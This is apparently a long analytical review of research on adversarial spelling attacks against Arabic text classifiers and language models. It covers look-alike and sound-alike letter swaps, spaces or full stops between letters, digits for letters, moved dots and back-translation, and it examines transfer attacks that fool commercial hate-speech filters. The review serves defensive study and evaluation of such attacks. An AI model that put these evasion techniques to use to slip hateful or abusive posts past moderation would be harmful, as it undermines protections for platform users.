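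Dialect identification is more sensitive, perhaps because spelling habits are evidence of where a writer comes from. Another possible reason is the number of categories to confuse, which is 26 in one of the dialect datasets. Alshahrani and Alshahrani's definition of success could raise the dialect rates further, because they count any attack that changes the answer to a wrong one, even if the original answer was also wrong. For example, they would count an attack that made a classifier switch from one wrong city's dialect to another's.

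The rates probably overstate the effect on ordinary text. Alshahrani and Alshahrani took the 250 texts from "representative samples", a term they do not define in the slides. Only 253 sentences in a collection of 112,000 qualified, which suggests that they kept only texts containing everything they wanted to change. An average tweet may have no diacritics and only one or two of the letters they changed.

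Neither MARBERT classifier changed any answers when the alif forms or diacritics changed, yet replacing ة with ه changed 119 of 250 answers on dialect. Accent stripping would produce this pattern, because it deletes diacritics and turns أ, إ and آ into ا but does not affect ة. The slides give no explanation. Still, a network that merely tolerated these changes would probably have changed at least one answer in 250, so the result strongly supports the evidence from MARBERT's tokenizer settings.

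### Mistakes made by ear

*Adversarial examples in Arabic language* (Laatyaoui and Saber, 2026) tests a different group of errors. The attack swaps س with ص, د with ض, and ت with ط. The consonants in each pair sound similar, except that the second is "heavy", pronounced with the back of the tongue raised. If the chosen word contains none of these six letters, the attack adds an alif to the end. Laatyaoui and Saber describe these errors as common in Arabic writing, but they differ from the interchangeable forms that people type out of habit, such as أ and ا or ة and ه.

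The attack picks words with a score that Gao and colleagues introduced:

score(xᵢ) = [F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)] + [F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)]

F is the classifier's output for part of the text. The first bracket measures how much word i adds to the words before it, and the second how much it adds to the words after it. With the invented classifier that adds up word scores, adding "beautiful" after "novel" in the review رواية جميلة ("a beautiful novel") raises the probability of a positive label from 0.52 to 0.89. On its own, "beautiful" raises it from 0.50, for an empty text, to 0.88. The score for "beautiful" is therefore 0.37 + 0.38 = 0.75, while "novel" scores only about 0.04.

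Laatyaoui and Saber fine-tuned BERT to label Arabic book reviews as positive or negative, shortening the reviews to about 33 words on average. They then altered one letter in each of the one, two or five highest-scoring words. For comparison, they tried random choices and Alshemali and Kalita's look-alike attack.

| Change | Accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.08% | – |
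| One letter in the top word | 71.84% | 2.24 |
| One letter in each of the top two words | 70.86% | 3.22 |
| One letter in each of the top five words | 69.23% | 4.85 |
| One letter in a random word | 72.88% | 1.20 |
| Two letters exchanged in a random word | 72.34% | 1.74 |
| One look-alike swap | 69.80% | 4.28 |

The study's headline loss of 3.44% is the average of the losses from changing one, two and five words. Changing one letter in the top word made the classifier wrong on only about 3% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. In the 2021 experiment, one look-alike swap changed the Bi-LSTM's label from right to wrong on about 32% of reviews.

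The kind of mistake explains only a small part of that gap, because look-alike swaps also did little damage to this classifier, lowering its accuracy by 4.28 points, compared with 25 points for the Bi-LSTM. One difference is that the Bi-LSTM had to choose among four ratings, while this classifier had to choose only between positive and negative.

The choice of model probably matters more. Laatyaoui and Saber used bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT whose vocabulary comes from English text. It probably has no tokens for whole Arabic words and at best splits them into single letters. Swapping a letter then changes one token and leaves the rest of the word intact, whereas the Bi-LSTM would have lost the whole word. If the vocabulary lacks some Arabic letters, words containing them were already unknown before the attack, and changing another letter in them would make no difference.

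An English model also starts with almost no knowledge of Arabic, which may be why it was only 74% accurate with two labels. One of the printed examples suggests that it relied on odd clues. The review calls a collection of articles "among the most beautiful I have read" and thanks the writer by name. The five-word attack misspelled "articles", "what", "I read", "thanks" and the writer's first name. The label changed to negative, although the attack had not altered أجمل ("most beautiful").

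A small loss on this model is therefore weak evidence of how Arabic models would do. Laatyaoui and Saber also tested their altered reviews on a sentiment classifier based on AraBERT. Of the 696 reviews that a single change caused the English model to misclassify, the AraBERT classifier got 219 wrong, or 31%. But they do not report how many of the 696 it got wrong before the change, so some of the 219 errors may not be due to the attack. An attack aimed at AraBERT might cause more errors, though, because they chose the words to mislead the English model.

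Some of these changes also produce real words. Alshahrani and Aksoy point out that swapping one letter turns حاسد ("envious") into حاصد ("a reaper"), and Laatyaoui and Saber use the same swap. An added alif can be correct grammar, since كتاب ("a book") becomes كتابا when it is the object of a verb. An added ة can also produce a different word. *Jais 3* mentions a prompt asking for traffic data in the "sport" area, where an extra ة may have turned الرياض ("Riyadh") into الرياضة ("sport").

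### Is the phonetic attack really dialect?

The phonetic attack by Alajmi and colleagues changes a tweet's dialect by replacing characters. They say Arabic has roughly 25 dialects, whose spelling differs particularly in masculine and feminine pronouns. They used the same models, tweets and training as in their diacritics experiment. The table also lists what is known about the models' pretraining and vocabularies.

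| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in percentage points | Average change to the text | Dialect in pretraining text | Arabic entries in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | 99% | 97% | 2 | 37% | A large amount | 100,000 |
| AraBERT | 94% | 91% | 3 | 28% | Little or none | About 60,000 |
| XLM-T | 94% | 80% | 14 | 36% | Some | About 14,000 |
| Multilingual BERT | 87% | 65% | 22 | 17% | Little or none | About 5,000 |
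| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 64% | 31 | 33% | About a third | At most 30,000 |

The printed example makes two changes to the sentence "a friend is the one who comforts you in hard times". It adds a hamza to الصديق ("the friend"), giving ألصديق, and an alif to هو ("he"), giving هوا. The added alif could reflect a dialect, since Egyptians say huwwa where standard Arabic has huwa. The added hamza looks more like a mistake by someone writing down the sound at the start of the word. Extra hamzas do occur in dialect writing, and the CODA conversion of the Cairo sentences removed 608 of them, but that does not show that people put them on the definite article.

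The other words stay in standard Arabic, so the result is a standard sentence with two odd spellings. Real dialect differs much more from standard Arabic. Abo Mokh and colleagues had translators write the same mathematics problems in standard Arabic and five dialects. In a problem about an egg farm, "his chickens" is دجاجاته in standard Arabic, جاجاته in Jordanian, ديايه in Emirati and فراخه in Egyptian. The Jordanian and Emirati versions follow local pronunciation, but the Egyptian one is a different word. "How much" is كم in standard Arabic, قديش in Jordanian and شحال in Moroccan, and no simple letter swap would turn one into another.

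The example is also much milder than the average attack. Its two changes affect about 7% of the sentence's 29 characters, or 10% if replacing a letter counts as two edits, while the averages in the table range from 17% to 37%. The attacks must have changed most tweets far more than this sentence, and Alajmi and colleagues do not list the replacements they allowed. The scores are therefore better evidence about misspelling by ear than about dialect.

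### Why did CAMeLBERT lose the most?

CAMeLBERT's 31-point fall is surprising because about a third of its training text was dialect. Rom and Bar describe AraBERT's training text as entirely standard Arabic, yet AraBERT lost only 3 points. Alajmi and colleagues conclude that CAMeLBERT generalizes poorly to Arabic it has not encountered. They attribute multilingual BERT's 22-point fall to its lack of dialect training, but by the same reasoning AraBERT should also have fallen sharply.

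CAMeLBERT's result is probably not due to chance. The smallest sample that fits both its 64% here and its 78.13% after adversarial training is 64 tweets, with 41 labelled correctly here and 50 after the training. A classifier with 95% accuracy would mislabel about three of 64 tweets, while CAMeLBERT would have mislabelled 23. The 2- and 3-point falls for MARBERT and AraBERT could well be due to chance if their samples were equally small.

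If the attack mostly created misspellings, training on dialect might not have helped much. A model trained on tweets can learn that people write هوا for "he", but it will learn little about spellings that people rarely use.

Vocabulary size fits the results somewhat better. The two models with the most Arabic entries lost the least, perhaps because a large vocabulary can include common misspellings as whole words. But CAMeLBERT lost more than XLM-T or multilingual BERT, despite having more Arabic entries than either. A large vocabulary also does not protect against every attack, since AraBERT got every tweet wrong under the look-alike attack.

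MARBERT also had the advantage of accent stripping, which would turn ألصديق back into الصديق, so only one of the two changes in the printed example would reach the network. AraBERT's tokenizer does not strip accents by default, which makes its result harder to explain. The look-alike attack changed the tweets given to AraBERT by 31% on average and the phonetic attack by 28%, but accuracy fell to 0% under the look-alike attack and only to 91% under the phonetic one. The phonetic attack may have had fewer replacements to choose from, or the web pages in AraBERT's training data may have contained similar misspellings.

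### Real dialect

The benchmark by Abo Mokh and colleagues uses actual dialect, but it tests mathematics rather than classification. Eleven language models answered 250 problems in each variety of Arabic. When the translators kept the original names and currencies, average accuracy was 70.0% in standard Arabic, 70.8% in Emirati, 69.1% in Jordanian, 66.1% in Egyptian, 61.9% in Saudi and 55.3% in Moroccan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.0% in standard Arabic to 84.4% in Moroccan, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.6% to 38.8%.

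The effect of writing in dialect thus depends heavily on the dialect and the model. Much of the Moroccan gap may come from vocabulary and grammar rather than spelling. Researchers could isolate the effect of spelling by keeping the words of a dialect text the same and varying only their spelling. *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) reports that a single dialect word can have more than 25 spellings, so there would be many variants to test.

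## How well do hate-speech detectors and large language models hold up?

A mix of spelling changes and machine translation lowered an Arabic hate-speech detector's macro-F1 from 88 to 74. Retraining the detector on altered tweets and adding two simple repair rules raised the score to 81. Large language models that classify comments in Moroccan Arabic also made more mistakes when researchers changed a few letters, with F1 falling by 0 to 13 points. These experiments do not show that large models are more robust than fine-tuned classifiers.

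### Why hateful posts are a different problem

Someone who posts an insult may want people to understand it and a filter to miss it, whereas a book reviewer has no reason to hide an opinion from software. The person posting the insult usually knows which word will get the post flagged, so they don't need to rank the words by querying the classifier, as researchers' attacks do. Changing the spelling of only that word may be enough. But they also get less feedback than most experiments assume, because a platform shows at most whether the post stayed up and never the probability behind the decision.

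Users can also evade filters without respelling words. Imam (2021), in *Adversary-Aware, Machine Learning-based Detection of Spam in Twitter Hashtags*, studied real campaigns that spread health-related spam through Arabic hashtags. The spammers posted from hijacked accounts, which spam detectors may be less likely to flag than new ones, and put text inside images. Imam built detectors for both tricks, including software that extracts Arabic and English text from images and a program that corrects the extraction errors. The best evidence of letter-level evasion by real users is still the news coverage of people who removed or moved dots in 2021.

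The two kinds of error also have different costs. A miss leaves a hateful post online, while a false alarm removes a harmless one. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, m the cost of a miss and a the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × m, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. Removal is the cheaper choice when

p > a ÷ (a + m)

If removing a harmless post is as bad as missing a hateful one, the platform should remove posts whose probability of being hateful is above 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.2. An attack that lowers a hateful post's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 therefore gets it past the 0.5 threshold but not the 0.2 one. With the lower threshold, the platform will also remove more harmless posts, and both thresholds are right only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

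### A detector for offensive and hateful tweets

Alshahrani and Aksoy found no earlier research on attacks against Arabic hate-speech detectors. Others had already studied the closely related problem of offensive language in a workshop paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Transformer-based Arabic Offensive Language Detectors* (2023), and a journal article, *Investigating the Robustness of Arabic Offensive Language Transformer-Based Classifiers to Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

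The main dataset, OSACT2020, has 10,000 tweets with two labels each. A tweet is offensive if it contains insults, threats or profanity, and every hateful tweet counts as offensive. Because hateful tweets were scarce, Alshahrani and Aksoy added 374 Levantine and 1,068 Tunisian examples from other collections, along with 4,136 offensive posts found on X with keyword searches. Three native speakers labelled the new posts.

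| | Original training tweets | Training set with added posts | Test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,000 | 12,578 | 2,000 |
| Offensive | 1,410 (20%) | 6,988 (56%) | 402 (20%) |
| Hateful | 361 (5%) | 5,590 (44%) | 101 (5%) |

The test set was left unchanged, so hateful tweets were as rare in it as in the original data. The keyword searches find posts that contain known offensive words in their usual spelling, so a detector trained on many such posts could come to depend on those spellings.

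The detector starts with MARBERTv2, a later version of MARBERT, which produces a vector for each token. A BiGRU, a small recurrent network that processes the sequence in both directions, combines these vectors. The network then splits into two branches, one for offensive language and one for hate speech. Training both branches together lets the many examples of offensive language improve the layers that the branches share.

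This combination was the best of 16 that Alshahrani and Aksoy tried. Its macro-F1 for hate speech was 85 with the original training data, 86 with the added posts, and 88 with both the added posts and joint training. The corresponding scores for offensive language were 93, 92 and 93. The test set has only 101 hateful tweets, so the improvements for hate speech amount to a few tweets.

The macro-F1 of 88 makes the detector look better at finding hateful tweets than it probably is. Its macro-averaged precision and recall were also 88, and these figures are consistent with a detector that found about 78 of the 101 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 23 of the other 1,899. Its F1 would then be about 77 on hateful tweets and 99 on the rest.

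On a platform where hateful posts are rarer, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. Suppose 500 posts in 100,000 are hateful, the detector's error rates stay the same, and nobody tries to evade it. It would find about 386 of the hateful posts and flag about 1,200 harmless ones, so about three out of four flagged posts would be harmless.

### What the attack did

Alshahrani and Aksoy deleted one word at a time to find which words most influenced the detector's answer on each label, then altered those words. Their program rotated through five kinds of change, one of which rewrote the whole tweet.

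| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a letter | حيوان ("animal") becomes خيوان, or a 7 replaces the ح |
| Insert spaces | وقح ("rude") becomes و ق ح |
| Delete a letter | تافهه ("silly") becomes تاهه |
| Exchange neighbouring letters | خائن ("traitor") becomes اخئن |
| Back-translation | A program translates the tweet into English and back into Arabic |

The replacement could be a look-alike, a letter from a neighbouring key, a digit, or a letter with a diacritic where its dots should be. Arabic chat users have long written digits in place of similar-looking letters, such as 7 for ح and 3 for ع.

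The program made only one altered version of each tweet, even if the detector still classified it correctly. This attack is much weaker than a search that continues until the label changes, which may partly explain why this detector's performance did not collapse as AraBERT's did in the sentiment experiments.

| Detector | Test tweets | Hate-speech macro-F1 | Offensive-language macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
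| Original | Unaltered | 88 | 93 |
| Original | Altered | 74 | 87 |
| Retrained | Altered | 78 | 88 |
| Retrained, with repair rules | Altered | 81 | 90 |
| Retrained | Unaltered | 86 | 92 |

F1 on the common class probably stayed above 95, so the 14-point fall in average F1 came almost entirely from the hateful class, whose F1 must have fallen from about 77 to just over 50.

That could mean many more misses, many more false alarms, or some of each. The macro-F1 would be 74 if false alarms stayed at 23 and the detector found only about 42 of the 101 hateful tweets after the attack, or if it still found 78 and false alarms rose to about 120. Alshahrani and Aksoy give precision and recall only for unaltered tweets, so it is unclear which happened. They also altered the harmless tweets, which a real attacker would have little reason to do.

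### Spelling changes and back-translation

Back-translation caused 43% of the errors on hate speech, inserted spaces caused 24%, and the other three spelling changes together caused 33%. If the rotation gave each kind of change to a fifth of the tweets, a back-translated tweet was about three times as likely to be mislabeled as a tweet with altered letters. The 14-point fall therefore reflects back-translation as well as spelling changes.

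For offensive language, inserted spaces caused 26% of the errors and deleted letters 23%. These were the two largest shares, so back-translation caused at most 23% and spelling changes at least 77%. Perhaps back-translation tends to lose the reference to a particular group while keeping the rest of the insult. It may also soften some tweets so much that they are no longer hateful, in which case the detector's new label would be correct.

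These percentages are based on few tweets, since each kind of change affected only about 20 of the 101 hateful ones. The errors also seem to include tweets that the detector had mislabelled before the attack.

Putting spaces between a word's letters hides it effectively because the word is split before the tokenizer can match it. The spaces also make Arabic letters lose their joined shapes, so people notice the change, but they can still read the word easily. People on social media were already writing this way in 2021.

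### Retraining and two repair rules

Alshahrani and Aksoy first retrained the detector on both clean and altered tweets. They normally delete digits and diacritics but kept them in the altered tweets so the network could learn from them. The retraining raised macro-F1 for hate speech from 74 to 78.

They then added two rules that change a tweet before it reaches the detector. One joins single letters separated by spaces, so و ق ح becomes وقح again. The other replaces a digit inside a word with the letter it resembles. Together, retraining and the rules recovered 7 of the 14 points lost on hate speech and 3 of the 6 lost on offensive language.

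On offensive language, the rules added 2 points and retraining added only 1. Alshahrani and Aksoy did not test the rules with the original detector, so it is unclear how much retraining would help a platform that already uses the rules. Retraining also lowered macro-F1 on unaltered tweets by 2 points for hate speech and 1 point for offensive language.

The two defences corrected over 80% of the errors from inserted spaces and 75–80% of those from replaced letters. They were less effective against deleted letters, exchanged letters and back-translation, which neither addresses.

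The digit rule works only if everyone uses the same digit for the same letter. Alshahrani and Aksoy treat 9 as و and 4 as ث, but Iraqi writers commonly use 9 for ص and 4 for غ. A fixed table will restore the wrong letter in some dialects, which may produce another misspelling. An attacker could also avoid the space rule by separating letters with full stops instead of spaces.

The retrained detector scored 81 on tweets containing the same five kinds of change as its training tweets. The researchers had selected the words in the test tweets to mislead the original detector, and they did not run a new attack against the retrained one. They also did not attack a detector trained on hate speech alone, so the experiment does not test whether joint training helped, although they cite other research suggesting that it can make networks more robust.

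### Language models on Moroccan comments

A large language model is a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can classify text if asked to answer "offensive" or "not offensive", and further training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, usually makes it better at this. For *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection in Moroccan Arabic*, Ouali, Raisi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 15 such models on comments in Darija, the spoken Arabic of Morocco.

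The comments came from two existing collections, which together held 21,630 comments after duplicates were removed. Some are in Arabic letters and some in Latin letters, so the results cover both scripts. In the larger collection, 53% of the comments are offensive, far more than on a real platform. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked that collection's labels against the other collection's broader definition of offensiveness, and native speakers reviewed the 2,626 disagreements. They changed 1,024 labels, about 7% of the larger collection. Some of the models' errors may therefore be on comments whose labels people would also dispute.

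F1 on unaltered comments ranged from 50 for the smaller version of Llama 2 to 88 for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. Ouali and colleagues attacked four models: GPT-4o Mini, ArabianGPT, Falcon Arabic, and AtlasChat, which is adapted to Moroccan Arabic. They altered about half of the test set, 1,778 comments, in seven ways, most of which changed two words per comment.

| Change | AtlasChat F1 | ArabianGPT F1 | Falcon Arabic F1 | GPT-4o Mini F1 |
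|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 80 | 81 | 88 |
| Neutral sentence added | 81 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Spaces between letters | 78 | 77 | 78 | 85 |
| Full stops between letters | 78 | 77 | 76 | 85 |
| Spaces between words deleted | 81 | 80 | 80 | 86 |
| Two letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard | 78 | 77 | 78 | 78 |
| Two characters changed at random | 80 | 79 | 79 | 86 |
| Vowel letters repeated | 80 | 80 | 81 | 87 |

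Most of the drops are small. Repeated vowels, the attack here most like ordinary elongation, lower no model's score by more than 2 points. Spaces and full stops inside words lower scores by 3 to 5 points.

The exception is GPT-4o Mini, which lost 10 points when keyboard neighbours replaced two letters but only 2 when two characters changed at random. The Arabic keyboard layout may explain this, because it places several look-alike letters side by side, including ض and ص, ق and ف, غ and ع, ش and س, and the trio ج, ح and خ. Hitting the next key can therefore produce a believable wrong word, whereas a random character is more likely to produce obvious nonsense. Ouali and colleagues do not offer an explanation, and this one does not account for why the other three models lost only 3 or 4 points.

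### Success rates that include old mistakes

The study's abstract gives attack success rates of up to 30%, but the rates for the seven changes in the table range from 10.27% to 23.20%. Some of these rates greatly exaggerate the harm. For example, adding a neutral sentence had a success rate of 11.58% against GPT-4o Mini, but the model's F1 was 88 both before and after.

An F1 of 88 on a roughly balanced set of comments implies that about 12% of the answers were wrong. The success rate therefore seems to include comments that GPT-4o Mini would have mislabelled anyway, which the usual definition excludes. GPT-4o Mini's rates for the other six changes are also close to its total share of errors, and so are AtlasChat's. ArabianGPT's and Falcon Arabic's rates do not fit this pattern, so the four models' rates may not be comparable, and the change in F1 is a safer measure.

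### More misses or more false alarms?

After an attack that put spaces between letters, AtlasChat and ArabianGPT had almost the same F1, but AtlasChat had lost precision (from 80% to 71%) and ArabianGPT had lost recall (from 80% to 70%). AtlasChat's recall and ArabianGPT's precision both rose from 84% to 86%.

Of 1,000 altered comments, half of them offensive, AtlasChat would miss 70 offensive comments and wrongly flag about 176 harmless ones. ArabianGPT would miss 150 and wrongly flag about 57. Their F1 scores are 78 for AtlasChat and 77 for ArabianGPT. A platform most worried about abuse getting through would prefer AtlasChat, and one most worried about silencing people would prefer ArabianGPT.

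AtlasChat may have learned to treat broken-up words as a sign of offensiveness. That would be reasonable for real comments, where people break up insults more often than harmless words, but it fails in an experiment that disguises both.

### Attacks borrowed from a smaller model

Ouali and colleagues also wanted to try white-box attacks, which require access to a model's parameters. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o Mini's parameters, so they attacked DarijaBERT, a BERT model for Moroccan Arabic, and then gave the altered comments to the four language models. An outsider could do the same against a commercial filter by altering comments to fool a public model and hoping that they also fool the filter.

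The program found the two words that most influenced DarijaBERT and generated several altered versions of each comment, looking for one that fooled the model. It found those words using attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each token, or gradients, which measure how much a small change to a token would affect the output. Gradients worked better. Combining both methods fooled DarijaBERT on 35% to 44% of comments, depending on the kind of spelling change.

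| Change | AtlasChat F1 | ArabianGPT F1 | Falcon Arabic F1 | GPT-4o Mini F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 80 | 81 | 88 |
| Neighbouring letters exchanged | 79 | 79 | 76 | 85 |
| Letter replaced | 76 | 73 | 77 | 76 |
| Letter deleted | 77 | 78 | 78 | 80 |
| Letter inserted | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Synonyms for two words | 69 | 70 | 80 | 73 |
| Whole comment paraphrased | 64 | 66 | 80 | 71 |

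The spelling attacks transferred to all four models. Inserting letters reduced every model's score to 75. GPT-4o Mini lost the most, 13 points, because it had started at least 6 points ahead of the others.

Falcon Arabic lost only 1 point to synonyms and paraphrases but 6 to inserted letters, so a model that handles rewording well can evidently still be vulnerable to spelling changes. AtlasChat had the opposite weakness, losing 18 points to paraphrases and 7 to inserted letters. Paraphrases mainly caused misses, with GPT-4o Mini's recall falling from 88% to 59% while its precision barely changed.

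### Retraining the language models

Ouali and colleagues then retrained ArabianGPT and GPT-4o Mini on the original comments plus altered ones. F1 on unaltered comments rose from 80 to 89 for ArabianGPT and from 88 to 91 for GPT-4o Mini. Both models also did better on all seven changes in the first table.

That looks like a successful defence, but the scores on altered comments rose by about as much as the scores on unaltered ones.

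| | ArabianGPT before | ArabianGPT after | GPT-4o Mini before | GPT-4o Mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on unaltered comments | 80 | 89 | 88 | 91 |
| Average F1 over the seven changes | 78.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The difference in the last row is the average drop in score caused by an attack. Retraining reduced this drop by 0.7 points for GPT-4o Mini and increased it by 1 point for ArabianGPT. Rounding in the original scores could explain part of either change. The models seem to have improved at the task in general, with little change in how much a respelling lowers their scores. More training on ordinary comments might have had a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

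This is still useful to a platform, which needs correct labels more than a small gap between two scores. But the study's largest reported gain, an improvement of 83.77% against added sentences, is misleading. It is the difference between the attacks' 7.23% success rate against GPT-4o Mini after retraining and a 91% rate from another team's study. The success rate against GPT-4o Mini itself was 11.58% before retraining.

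### Moved dots on Telegram

*Evading Detection or Triggering False Alarms*, a paper from the 2026 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes an attack in which a program changes only the placement of consonantal dots on Arabic letters, imitating what users in conflict regions do to avoid moderation. The Moroccan experiments did not test such changes separately.

The researchers tested the program on Telegram messages and standard Arabic datasets. They attacked older neural sentiment classifiers and openly available language models, including one from the French company Mistral. Accuracy fell significantly even when the program changed very little of the text. They conclude that people who run bots could get propaganda past detectors built on such models.

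Sentiment is only an indirect clue to a bot. Coordinated campaigns often use strongly emotional language, so a system might look for unusually angry or enthusiastic messages. If a moved dot makes an angry message seem neutral, the system loses that clue, but it could still use others, such as how often the account posts. The result is more relevant to moderation based on a message's wording. It shows that look-alike changes can also mislead a large language model, which is consistent with GPT-4o Mini's trouble with letters replaced by their keyboard neighbours.

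### Are large models more robust than fine-tuned classifiers?

On unaltered text, the large models had no overall advantage over DarijaBERT, the closest comparison. DarijaBERT's F1 was about 86, below GPT-4o Mini's 88 but above the other three models that Ouali and colleagues attacked. It also beat Mistral Small 3, which has 24 billion parameters and scored 81.

The spelling changes fooled DarijaBERT on 35% to 44% of comments and the four large language models on about 15% to 30%. But the program had searched for changes that would mislead DarijaBERT, which would have given any other model an advantage, whatever its size. An attack designed around GPT-4o Mini's answers might have reversed the order.

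In an earlier Moroccan study, Abdellaoui and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers without using the models' parameters. The table lists the success rates of these attacks, as quoted by Ouali and colleagues, alongside those for GPT-4o Mini before retraining.

| Change | Fine-tuned classifiers in the earlier study | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full stops between letters | 29% | 14.3% |
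| Spaces between letters | 24% | 14.1% |
| Random characters | 18% | 13.8% |
| Spaces between words deleted | 16% | 13.9% |
| Vowel letters repeated | 13% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o Mini has the lower rate in every row. The gap is wide when something separates the letters of a word and almost zero when vowels repeat. Its rates also seem to include its ordinary mistakes, so the attacks probably did even less harm than the rates suggest. However, the two studies used different test comments and may have chosen the altered words differently. GPT-4o Mini seems to handle broken-up words better, but these studies can't establish that its size is the reason, because its training data and tokenizer were also different.

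Results for the other language models offer little evidence that larger models resist these attacks better. Inserting spaces or full stops between letters succeeded 17% to 19% of the time against ArabianGPT and Falcon Arabic, and about 23% of the time against AtlasChat, close to the 24% for spaces against the earlier classifiers. AtlasChat has the most specific training in Moroccan Arabic, but at 2 billion parameters it is also among the smallest of the 15 models. The study used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o Mini, so newer models may do better.

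## Does the altered text still mean the same to a reader?

Altered texts probably keep their meaning in many cases, but in the main studies of Arabic spelling attacks, researchers did not test this with readers. They relied on their own judgement or on automatic similarity scores, which can be lower for a harmless change than for one that reverses the meaning. An altered text is an adversarial example only if people would still give it the original label, and some published examples seem to fail that condition.

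### When the result is another word

Alshahrani and Aksoy introduce their hate-speech experiment with two examples of possible attacks. In the first, replacing the س in حاسد (ḥāsid, "envious") with ص gives حاصد (ḥāṣid, "reaper"), so "you are envious" becomes "you are a reaper". In the second, changing one letter turns المفسدة ("corrupting") into المفيدة ("useful"), and a complaint about someone's corrupting judgments becomes praise for their useful wisdom. The noun's spelling doesn't change, but Alshahrani and Aksoy translate it first as "judgments" and then as "wisdom", so changing one word can also affect how people understand the word beside it.

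According to the paper, both sentences change from negative to positive, so a classifier that changes its answer would be right. The paper uses the examples to show how sensitive Arabic models are to small spelling differences, but a good model has to be sensitive when a single letter separates "corrupting" from "useful".

The "reaper" example is less clear than "useful wisdom". Calling someone a reaper is odd, and س and ص sound similar, so a reader might take the word for a misspelling of "envious" and still see an insult. "Useful wisdom" reads normally, so a reader would have no reason to look for another word.

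These sentences are illustrations, not results from the experiment. But the attack Alshahrani and Aksoy ran could have made the same changes, because it sometimes replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and س is next to both ص and ي on the standard Arabic layout. They do not mention discarding replacements that formed real words.

Diacritics can also turn a word into a different one. Alajmi and colleagues acknowledge this, yet claim their diacritics attack preserves meaning. The claim holds only if the program added the right marks or readers ignored the wrong ones.

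### Can readers repair a misspelling?

Alshemali and Kalita avoided most of these problems by discarding look-alike swaps that produced real words, although their filter missed مميع ("watered down"). The swaps they kept are mostly misspellings, so their attack depends on readers working out the intended word. They believe most readers can, but they did not test this.

In support, they cite a 2006 study by Rayner, White and Liversedge, in which people read text with jumbled letters only about 11% more slowly. But jumbling a word keeps all its letters, while a look-alike swap replaces one.

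Seeing a word with two letters swapped may also help Arabic readers recognise the original word less than it helps readers of European languages. In masked priming experiments, a string of letters appears too briefly for people to notice, followed by a string they have to judge. In European languages, people usually recognise a word faster if the hidden string is the same word with two letters swapped. *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic* found no such benefit when people had to decide whether a string was an Arabic word, but did find one when they only had to decide whether two strings matched. These experiments measure an early step in recognising single words, so they do not show that people would misunderstand a jumbled word in a sentence, but they make it risky to assume that results from English apply to Arabic.

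Some misspellings can be corrected in more than one way. For example, ممبع is one look-alike swap away from both ممتع ("interesting") and مميع ("watered down"). The rest of a review will often show which word was intended, but readers couldn't tell from a review that said only "a ممبع book".

### Counting edits and comparing vectors

Alajmi and colleagues measured the change to each tweet in three ways. The first is edit distance. Changing حاسد to حاصد replaces one letter, so the distance is 1, or 25% of the word's four letters.

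The second, cosine similarity, compares two vectors:

cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |A| is the length of A. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A simple way to turn a word into a vector is to count its letters. With the letters in the order ح, ا, س, د, ص, "envious" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and "reaper" is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). A · B is 3 and each vector has length 2, so the similarity is 3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75.

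The third measure uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a neural network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. It converts the cosine into a score based on the angle between the vectors:

USE similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine similarity) ÷ π

A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41.4 degrees out of a possible 180, so this formula gives 0.77.

The table applies the three formulas to four changes to حاسد. The last two columns use letter counts instead of scores from the actual encoder, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

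| Change | Result | Effect on meaning | Edits ÷ letters | Cosine | Angle-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diacritic | حاسِد | None | 25% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Three tatweels | حاســـد | None | 75% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Look-alike swap | حاسذ | Not a word, but probably recoverable | 25% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Similar-sounding letter | حاصد | Becomes "reaper" | 25% | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The tatweels count as the largest change on all three measures, although they add no meaning. None of the measures distinguishes a harmless misspelling from a different word.

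Edit distance also depends on whether replacing a letter counts as one edit or two. Alajmi and colleagues count it as one in their formula, but as a deletion plus an insertion when they explain the look-alike results. Changing "envious" to "reaper" would be a 25% change by the formula and a 50% change by the explanation.

### Why a sentence encoder is a poor judge of spelling changes

A trained encoder should do better than letter counts on ordinary text, because it can learn that two differently spelled words have similar meanings. But like a classifier, it has to convert characters into numbers, and an unusual spelling can disrupt that step. If a diacritic turns "envious" into the unknown token, the sentence's vector may change a lot while its meaning stays the same. Conversely, replacing "corrupting" with "useful" changes a sentence's meaning, but the two versions may get similar vectors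 because they share all their other words.

Alshahrani and Aksoy argue that some of their detector's losses occur because models like MARBERTv2 give slightly altered text a vector far from that of the original. An encoder with the same weakness would indicate a change in meaning when the classifier failed, even if a reader saw none.

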